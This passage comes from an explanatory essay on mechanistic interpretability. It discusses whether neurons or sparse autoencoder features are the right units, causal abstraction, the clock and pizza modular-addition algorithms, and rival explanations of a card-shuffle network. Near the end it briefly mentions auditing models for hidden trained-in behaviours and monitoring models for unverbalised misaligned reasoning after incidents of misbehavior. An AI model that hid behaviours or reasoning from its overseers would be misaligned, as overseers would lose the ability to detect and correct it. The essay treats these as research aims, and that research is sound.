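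Something similar may happen in real networks. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that individual features could be unstable across independently trained sparse autoencoders while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some directions, such as the plane in this example. If this holds generally, the claim that a model has a certain feature may depend partly on the random seed, and claims about a whole subspace are safer. But a subspace is harder to describe in words, and people adopted sparse autoencoders to get parts with short descriptions. More recording would not help researchers choose between two such dictionaries, since both fit the same data.

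### Back to neurons

Researchers had often compared features with neurons, and features seemed to give much sparser descriptions. Arora and colleagues found that these comparisons had used the wrong numbers to represent the neurons. An MLP first calculates its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by another set of weights to get the output that it adds to the model's running total. Earlier studies had used this output as the baseline instead of the activations, and each number in the output mixes contributions from all the neurons.

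Arora and colleagues tested the difference on Llama 3.1 8B with unfinished sentences such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". Some were harder, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with a noun further back. Using 300 pairs of sentences per task, they estimated how much each neuron affected the choice of verb and kept the most important ones as a circuit. On 40 new pairs, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation and calculated

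faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) ÷ (full model − nothing).

Each term is the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's, and "nothing" means that they ablated all the neurons. If the difference is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6 ÷ 4 = 0.9. They also ablated only the circuit, which should remove the model's preference for the right verb if the circuit includes everything important.

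Switching from the MLPs' outputs to the neurons' activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect results on both tests. The model has roughly 460,000 neurons, and each can be active or inactive at any given token.

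Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the sentences came from templates. But Arora and colleagues also studied questions in which the model must identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and the researchers could change the answer by changing these neurons' activations. This required no new kind of access, since the activations they used had been available in every earlier study.

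In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that presents a working hypothesis. Cammarata had earlier helped produce some of the best-known evidence for superposition. The essay argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread this evidence.

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both have in common. In another case, a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and Cammarata and Olah had assumed that the network was storing it there for later neurons to retrieve. On a second look, Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

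Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds. If superposition, in which networks mix unrelated things because they run out of neurons, were the main cause of messy neurons, the small versions should have been the hardest to interpret. The results are good evidence against that explanation for this family of image networks, though they don't tell us much about language models.

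For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, and the audits count the two signs separately. About 90% of these neuron signs had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

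Most of this increase could come from how neurons are examined and counted rather than from the networks themselves. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might call the neuron polysemantic, but watching it develop would show one job that had grown. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool covered only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

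Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that people also find patterns in most random directions in activation space, so a convincing description of a neuron needs a stricter test than a list of the inputs that activate it most.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran several stricter tests on another Qwen model. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This test is fairly easy because the alternatives were random texts, so a vague description might pass. In a harder test, they used descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations word by word, then replaced the real values with the predictions. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that the method could have undone. They also used the descriptions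 to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are polysemantic. One, for example, responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. But most have a single function, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect.

### Judging neurons by what they contribute

Most descriptions of neurons concern the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the running total. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by its activation. Whatever the input, it can therefore move the total only in the direction set by that list, if the activation is positive, or in the opposite direction, if it is negative. This is why it makes sense for Cammarata to count the two signs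 separately.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only when it is active, even though it has a single function, which is to promote "John".

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs usually kept roughly the same meaning. They generally had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

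The results from 2026 all favour neurons, but they don't measure the same thing:

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | One main job for each sign of a neuron's activation | About 90% of cases |
| Tigges and colleagues | One computational function with nearly all of the effect | Most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | Two unrelated concepts in a neuron's contribution at the same time | About 1% of cases or fewer |

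A neuron can have a coherent output without a coherent set of inputs, as the "John" neuron does. Full observability lets researchers see both, but they still have to decide which one defines the neuron's function.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests how neurons can work well as units of description even though networks use superposition. Linsefors expects networks to compress features in the running total but not in the neurons. All the layers share the running total, which in Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096 numbers for each token. The model's 460,000 neurons all write to it, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Linsefors argues that also using superposition in the neurons would produce too much interference. If this is right, neurons may be good units for describing an MLP, while the running total needs something more like a dictionary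 of features.

### What good labels leave unexplained

Cammarata's essay drew much praise but also strong criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that would not make the underlying problems any easier. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote several of the patching studies, thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

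Hilton can be right even if 90% of neurons have one main job. ARC wants explanations from which one can derive a network's accuracy, and it has not achieved this even for a network with 432 weights. A list of neuron labels falls far short of such an explanation. Researchers at Transluce, where several of Arora's co-authors work, favour neurons as units of description, but they have similarly objected that good labels did not suffice to explain complex behaviour.

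Labelling each neuron correctly isn't enough to explain what a network computes, as the one-bit adder from the microprocessor shows. Suppose we know that one neuron is active when the first bit is 1 and another when the second bit is 1. To find out whether the network calculates the sum, the carry or something else, we also need to know how later neurons combine the two. A circuit of 200 well-labelled neurons contains 19,900 pairs that might interact, and many computations involve more than two neurons at a time.

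Larger models also use more neurons for each token. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested to zero and found that the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) followed up by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

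In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons required for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token. The lower share suggests that larger models are more selective, but anyone who wants to explain a particular prediction has to deal with the larger number.

### Splitting up the weights

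Interpreting weights instead of activations is also hard because of superposition, even though the weights are what the network learned and researchers know their exact values.

In the example with three features, the later unit for Korean text has a weight of 1 from unit 1 and 0 from unit 2. To see how a citation affects it, we multiply these weights by the citation's activations:

1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5

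The −0.5, which researchers call an interference weight, is there only because three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane. Someone who calculated it might wrongly conclude that the network has learned to treat citations as evidence against Korean.

Interference weights do have effects. This one halves the response to a Korean text with a citation. It makes no difference when there is a citation but no Korean, because the negative total becomes zero, which is the correct response. Another network might have an identical weight of −0.5 for a good reason, such as stopping a unit that detects the fruit "apple" from responding to news about the company. To tell the two weights apart, researchers would have to find out how often the features occur together and whether the network does better or worse without the connection.

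Large models may have very many such weights. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1 ÷ √4,096, or 0.016. Each overlap is small, but a million features form about 500 billion pairs. A complete table of the connections between features could therefore consist mostly of exact numbers that carry no information about the algorithm.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to solve this problem by splitting the weights themselves into parts. Their basic piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. Many different sets of such pieces add up to the same weights. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The first output is 3 times the first input plus the second, and the second output is the first input plus 3 times the second. Here are two ways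 to split it:

| | First output | Second output | Result for (1, 1) | Result for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Split A, piece 1** | 2x + 2y | 2x + 2y | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| **Split A, piece 2** | x − y | −x + y | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| **Split B, piece 1** | 3x + y | 0 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| **Split B, piece 2** | 0 | x + 3y | (0, 4) | (0, −2) |

Both splits give the right totals, but for these inputs, split A needs only one piece at a time, while split B always needs both. If the inputs were usually (1, −3) or (3, −1), the reverse would be true. We can't choose between the splits from the weights alone, so the method has to take into account how the network uses the weights on real data.

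Braun and colleagues set four requirements:

- **Faithful to the parameters:** the pieces must add up to the network's original weights.
- **Minimal:** the network should need as few pieces as possible for any given input.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** the output should stay the same when researchers ablate the unnecessary pieces in any combination, fully or partly.
- **Simple:** each piece should do as little as possible. Otherwise, one could call the whole network a single piece and stop there.

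Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest to achieve. Suppose one piece raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Ablating both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but ablating only one changes the score by 5. Braun and colleagues therefore count both as necessary. They can't test every combination, because even 100 pieces allow about 10³⁰. Instead, during training, they search for the ablations that do the most damage and adjust the pieces to withstand them, which is why they call the method adversarial parameter decomposition.

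Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Compared with methods that learn features from activations, it offered a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of parts in use, and its parts split less often into narrower ones. The parts were about as easy to interpret as those features. In the attention layers, the method found computations that several heads carry out together, which studying one head at a time would miss. They also rewrote by hand the part of the network that helps to predict emoticons, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected.

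Linsefors adds that the method found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons, which would be surprising if the neurons stored many extra functions in superposition. This somewhat supports the return to neurons, but the model is about 120 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, and larger models may differ.

The method also replaces the choice of a unit with other choices. Braun and colleagues assume that a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. They are not sure that their measure of simplicity is the best one. But they do state their criteria openly, and anyone with the weights can check how well a given set of pieces meets them. That is harder to do with a criterion such as "has one main job". (Other researchers avoid the problem by training networks with mostly zero weights from the start.)

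### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers testing a choice of unit first state precisely which behaviour they want to explain. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, they can check whether the rest of the population also carries it. If a pattern across many neurons seems important, they can check whether a few of those neurons are enough.

Neuroscientists studying the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, could still read out details of an animal's task after leaving out all the neurons that were individually selective for those details. A study of only the selective neurons would have missed the information carried by the others.

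A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, and how easily a property can be read out is a poor guide to its importance for the model. Scientists can tell the category of a picture a person is viewing from activity in large parts of the visual system, but only some of these areas predict how the person will classify it. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to remove or change the information and check that later steps change as expected.

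By this standard, neurons explain subject-verb agreement in Llama well, because the model still chose the right verb when Arora and colleagues kept only a small set of them working normally. Results for other purposes are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons steered about as well as methods that require training, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine many neurons, so a single neuron may be too small a unit for this task. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

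Hu and colleagues allow that several levels may each capture part of a mechanism. This view leads to definite predictions. For example, if the running total is in superposition and the neurons are not, a dictionary of features should do much better than the individual numbers in the running total, but little better than neurons inside an MLP. The results by Arora and colleagues fit the prediction about MLP neurons.

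### Was description the bottleneck, or did access speed things up?

These changes of mind support the view that our understanding of networks is limited largely by our concepts. Cammarata reinterpreted the neuron for cats and cars in a network that people had studied for years with every activation available. Arora and colleagues got circuits 100 times smaller by using a different set of numbers taken from the same forward pass. In both cases the data were already complete, so better data would not have exposed the mistake sooner.

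But access to the networks also let researchers find these mistakes. Cammarata could retrain InceptionV1 at many sizes to see whether neurons become messier when there are too few of them. Shone and Dunlap could switch neurons off and move their outputs between layers, and anyone can retrain a sparse autoencoder with a new seed to see which features reappear. A neuroscientist who doubts that single neurons are the right unit cannot regrow the same brain with a third as many cells.

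The history of neuroscience gives a rough idea of how much the choice of units matters. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists around 1970 proposed that single cells represent objects such as faces. Over the following decades, neuroscientists turned to populations of cells, and by about 2012 to how a population's activity changes over time. Interpretability researchers moved from neurons to features and back to neurons within about six years.

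This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of access, because interpretability researchers could also borrow ideas that neuroscientists had taken decades to develop, and can now use AI agents to run experiments, as Tigges and colleagues did. But Hu and colleagues note that people who studied image networks repeated much of neuroscience's path despite knowing where it had led. And agents can only run thousands of experiments on a network because they have access to it.

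A field can also revise its views quickly without getting closer to the truth. The case for neurons in 2026 rests partly on looser definitions of what counts as a neuron doing a single job, so the return to neurons may not be final. The field has still made progress, because the newer claims are easier to test. In 2023, the main evidence for features was that people found them easier to interpret. Newer studies measure how much of a behaviour a circuit preserves, how well a description predicts activations, and whether a decomposition holds up under ablations chosen to break it. All of these tests need full access. The choice of description seems to have been the main obstacle to understanding networks, but with full access, it seems to have taken years rather than decades to discover that a description was wrong.

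Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that its priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on describing models at several levels of abstraction and on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words. Most of Lindsey's reasons are practical, including the need to investigate recent incidents of model misbehavior, so the shift is not evidence that a full decomposition is impossible.

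## Many mechanisms for one behaviour, many explanations for one mechanism

Researchers who agree on what to count as a part may still end up with several explanations of the same behaviour. Sometimes different networks do the same task in different ways, so an explanation that is true of one network is false of another. Several explanations may also fit a single network, even if researchers know all its weights. Full observability helps much more with telling mechanisms apart than with choosing among explanations of the same mechanism, though people often confuse these two problems.

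### Different weights, same calculation

Two networks can have very different weights and still do exactly the same calculation. The units in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. ARC's 16-unit network therefore has 16!, or about 21 trillion, equivalent versions.

The sizes of the weights can differ too. ReLU units, such as those in ARC's networks, replace a negative total with zero. If we multiply all the weights coming into such a unit by a positive number a (along with any constant the unit adds), its activation also becomes a times as large, because

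max(0, a × total) = a × max(0, total).

Dividing the outgoing weights by *a* then cancels the change. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 turns an input of 1 into 3 × 2 = 6. With weights of 30 and 0.2, it still produces 6.

These symmetries cause few problems once researchers know about them, since they can match units by when they are active and rescale them before comparing. But a large weight or activation does not by itself show that a unit is important. Some experiments can also give misleading results. Ablating the unit by setting its activation to 0 has the same effect in both versions, but setting it to 5 raises the output from 6 to 10 in one and lowers it from 6 to 1 in the other.

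### Clock and pizza

Networks with the same behaviour can also differ in the calculation itself. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. For example, the neurons that drive a crab's stomach can produce much the same rhythm with quite different connection strengths. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in small transformers they trained on modular addition. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because counting starts again after 12. The networks used 59 numbers.

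Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The researchers found two ways of getting from there to the answer:

- **Clock:** add the angles. 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.
- **Pizza:** find the point halfway between the two numbers and double its angle. The point halfway between 10 and 3 is at 15°, and doubling this gives 30°.

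The pizza method also works for 6 + 7, which has the same answer. The halfway point is at 195°, on the opposite side of the circle, but doubling it gives 390°, which is again 30°. The halfway points of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers cut the circle into slices.

A network gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the scores for a + b are

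clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is zero for 1 and 7, because they are on opposite sides and their halfway point is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the halfway point can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, even though their answers differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different spacing. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

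Intact networks of both types got every sum right, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. The researchers compared how well each formula fit the networks' scores. In one network, they had fixed the attention so that it could not depend on the input. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

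They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in the representation of each number. The clock method multiplies the two numbers' coordinates, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. In 2 × 5, for instance, raising the 2 by one adds 5, while raising the 5 by one adds 2. The pizza method starts with a sum, where it doesn't matter which of the two we raise. The responses to the two numbers had a similarity of 99% in the network with fixed attention, but only 33% in a standard one.

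Neuroscientists can rarely establish anything this specific about an animal, so full access helps here. But the answer may not hold for another network. When Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened the attention in their networks, training began to produce pizzas instead of clocks, and wider networks switched sooner. Some networks may have combined the two. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, met the researchers' strict standard for a circle. Some of the others contained lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms behind these for later work.

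Whether clock and pizza are different also depends on how closely we look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us work out a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and a remainder of 10 after division by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on it, and with enough circles only one number belongs to every group. The number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

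On this view, a clock network and a pizza network are like two programs that follow the same plan but store their data differently. Knowing this may be enough to understand why the method works, but anyone who wants to edit the weights still has to find out which version a network uses.

### Two explanations of one network

The second problem arises even in a network with two hidden units. The network below calculates XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR also gives the sum bit of the one-bit adder in the microprocessor.

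h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is "OR but not AND". The unit h₁ is active if at least one input is 1, h₂ is active if both are, and the network outputs 1 when h₁ is active without h₂. Another is "count minus twice the carry". Here h₁ counts the ones, h₂ is the carry, and the output is what remains of the count after carrying. Both explanations fit all four rows, and we can't learn anything more about the weights, because we wrote them down ourselves.

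The two explanations can give different answers if we allow other inputs. With x = 2 and y = 0, one input is on and the other is off, so "OR but not AND" gives 1. The counting explanation gives 0, because the count is 2 and the carry is 1. The network outputs 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, which matches counting. Counting fails with x = 3 and y = 0, however, so only the original formula fits every input. The number 3 contains one pair to carry, which leaves 1, but the network outputs 3 − 2 × 2 = −1.

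It is not obvious that such inputs should count as evidence. If we want to know how the network calculates XOR, its output at 2 or 3 hardly matters, just as a description of how a kitchen scale works isn't wrong because the scale would break under a car. But we may also want to know what the network will do in general, which the weights determine for every input. People who use a network usually have some interest in this, since real inputs often differ from the training data, and unusual inputs may matter most to someone checking a language model for dangerous behaviour. It seems sensible to count any input that the network might plausibly receive, and to state the range of inputs that an explanation is meant to cover.

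### Tens of thousands of explanations

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to test every explanation of certain kinds. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed XOR perfectly.

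They searched for explanations in two common ways. In the circuit-first search, they tested every possible part of the network and kept the parts, or circuits, that could do the task perfectly alone. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

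In the algorithm-first search, the researchers started from a way of calculating XOR and looked for units that could carry out its intermediate steps. A match counted only if patching those units always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They tried just two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation in the algorithm-first search, and none did in the circuit-first search. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, even though they had only ten units in total.

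These numbers probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit, and some of them differ only in cases that can't arise. For example, one unit in the circuit is on unless both inputs are 1, another is on only if neither input is 1, and a later unit combines the two. In one explanation, the later unit is on if either of the earlier units is on, while in another it copies the first unit. These explanations differ only when the second unit is on and the first is off, which can't happen because the first is always on when neither input is 1.

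Other disagreements are more serious. The same later unit is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when exactly one is 1. If we set the threshold between "off" and "on" below the middle value, the unit signals "not both". If we set it above the middle value, the unit signals "exactly one", so it has already solved the task before the last layer. Both interpretations passed every check. This disagreement arises partly from insisting on describing units as logic gates, since a label with three levels would have made the choice of threshold unnecessary.

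Networks that did several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models do a huge number of tasks, so they might have fewer rival explanations than these tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

### Causal abstraction

The test in the algorithm-first search comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its variables with parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Researchers check this with activation patching. They copy a variable's value from one run of the algorithm into another, do the same with the matching activation in the network, and see whether the two give the same answer. The share of tests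 in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. For example, we can test "OR but not AND" on the XOR network by matching OR with h₁ and AND with h₂. We save h₂ = 1 from the input (1, 1) and insert it into the run on (0, 1), so the network's output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. We read outputs above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0, so the network's answer is 0. The same swap in the algorithm makes OR and AND both true, so its answer is also 0. The two agree for every other swap as well, so "OR but not AND" has an accuracy of 100%, but so does "count minus twice the carry".

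We can tell the explanations apart by comparing the exact outputs. If we insert h₁ = 2 from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1), the output is 2. Counting predicts this, because a count of 2 with no carry leaves 2. If h₁ only stood for OR, the swap should change nothing, because OR is true for both inputs. Which explanation fits therefore depends on how precisely we compare the outputs, even when the network, inputs and swaps are the same.

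In a large network, a variable may correspond to a direction in activation space or to something more complicated, so researchers train a mapping that translates activations into variables. Distributed alignment search, the method involved in the dispute over patching directions, uses linear mappings that can only rotate the space. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear.

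Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that does the task. Their proof covers the version of causal abstraction that researchers use in practice, in which the inserted values come from runs on other inputs. It requires that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, that every layer can still lead to every answer, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers. It also assumes that one could list all the inputs, which is true of text.

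Roughly, the proof works because a flexible enough mapping can recover the original input from the activations. It can then compute what the algorithm would do with that input and, after a swap, produce activations that lead to the required answer. The mapping then implements the algorithm, and the network does little more than keep its inputs distinct.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task like the one with Mary and John. The algorithm they tested checks whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse, and chooses a name accordingly. With a small neural network as the mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights. Such models can't do the task, so they don't contain an algorithm for it.

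Linear mappings did much worse on untrained models, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with a model's ability to do the task. The researchers are therefore tempted to trust only linear mappings, but admit that they can't justify this. There is good evidence that networks store some features non-linearly, and a linear mapping would miss those. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

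The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A flexible mapping failed when the researchers tested it on names that were not in its training data. On a simpler task, one of their three algorithms matched the network only about half the time even with a flexible mapping, probably because the mapping was too small. So a good match is still informative if the mapping is simple or works on new kinds of input, although nobody knows exactly how simple it has to be.

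### Two teams and a deck of five cards

In all these cases, researchers set out to find rival explanations, but in another, two teams tried to find the right one and reached different conclusions.

The task was group multiplication, for example combining two shuffles of five cards. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and the network had to output the single shuffle equivalent to two given shuffles done in order. The network had one hidden layer and got every combination right.

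Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network uses matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for shuffles a and b, multiplies them, and compares the result with each possible answer c:

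score(c) = trace of ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, which is highest when c is the right answer. Their evidence was strong. Two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and the researchers could recover the product of the matrices from the hidden units. When they removed the part of the activations corresponding to the more important product, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing the parts the explanation treats as irrelevant did not hurt its performance.

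Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and training. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in one trivial case where the "matrix" is a single number that marks a shuffle as odd or even. Instead, they noticed that most units received only a few distinct values from each shuffle.

Suppose a unit helps to check whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves this card to some place, and the second shuffle fills place 5 with the card from some place. The card in place 1 ends up in place 5 only if these two places are the same. The unit gets one number for each:

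| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the first shuffle puts the card** | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| **Where the second shuffle gets the card for place 5** | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers add to zero exactly when the places match, so if the unit is active, the card has not ended up in place 5. The unit is also inactive when the total is negative, so the network needs other units with the signs reversed. With 25 checks like this, one for each pair of starting and final places, the network can identify the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call a set such as "all shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5" a coset.

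Stander and colleagues think most of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well. This is because, for the more important set of matrices, the trace equals the number of cards that c and the right answer put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 5 − 1 = 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 3 − 1 = 2. A network that counts matching places therefore produces the same scores as one that multiplies matrices.

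They also found evidence that favours cosets. Under the coset explanation, the units only need to distinguish zero from everything else, so they should work even better if negative totals also counted as activity. The matrix explanation doesn't predict this improvement. When the researchers replaced each unit's "negative becomes zero" step with the absolute value, average accuracy over 128 networks stayed at practically 100% and the remaining error shrank.

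Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconciled the two explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by finding a structure that both earlier teams had overlooked. With five cards, for instance, a network can learn five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space. The matrices rearrange these points just as the shuffles rearrange the cards. The matrices from the first explanation are therefore part of the network's description, but they act on a small set of points that plays much the same role as the cards.

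To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that uses a network's weights to calculate a minimum accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. If the account captures how the network works, the program should be faster than trying every pair of shuffles and still guarantee a high accuracy. It was three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained, but not for the other 55%. From the earlier explanations alone, they could not calculate a useful guarantee faster than by trying every pair.

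All three teams could see every weight and test every possible input, and the mathematics of shuffles is well understood, but two of them still disagreed about what a network with 128 hidden units was doing. The later teams made progress by noticing new patterns in the same kind of weights and by designing tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation was right.

### Adding criteria

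Researchers can respond to rival explanations by adding criteria that rule some of them out. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity, the obvious criterion to add, is enough. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more unit. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out.

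Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a firmer position, arguing that each network contains one explanation of its own behaviour, the computation it carries out, and that researchers should try to extract it. A good explanation must match the network's activations layer by layer, not just its outputs. By this standard, "count minus twice the carry" is a better explanation of the XOR network than "OR but not AND", because it predicts that h₁ is 2 when both inputs are 1.

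This rules out many rivals, but an exact copy of the network would match its activations best and explain nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point formally. Every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and shorter interpretations depend on which details we choose to ignore. So there may well be one computation, but we can summarise it in many ways, and we have to choose a level of detail before we can ask which summary is best.

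Stability is another possible criterion. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that researchers can find a substantially different circuit when they replace their examples with others that have the same meaning. A circuit that remains stable under such replacements is more likely to reflect the network than the choice of examples. The same reasoning applies to sparse autoencoders, whose features can depend on the random seed.

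### Living with several explanations

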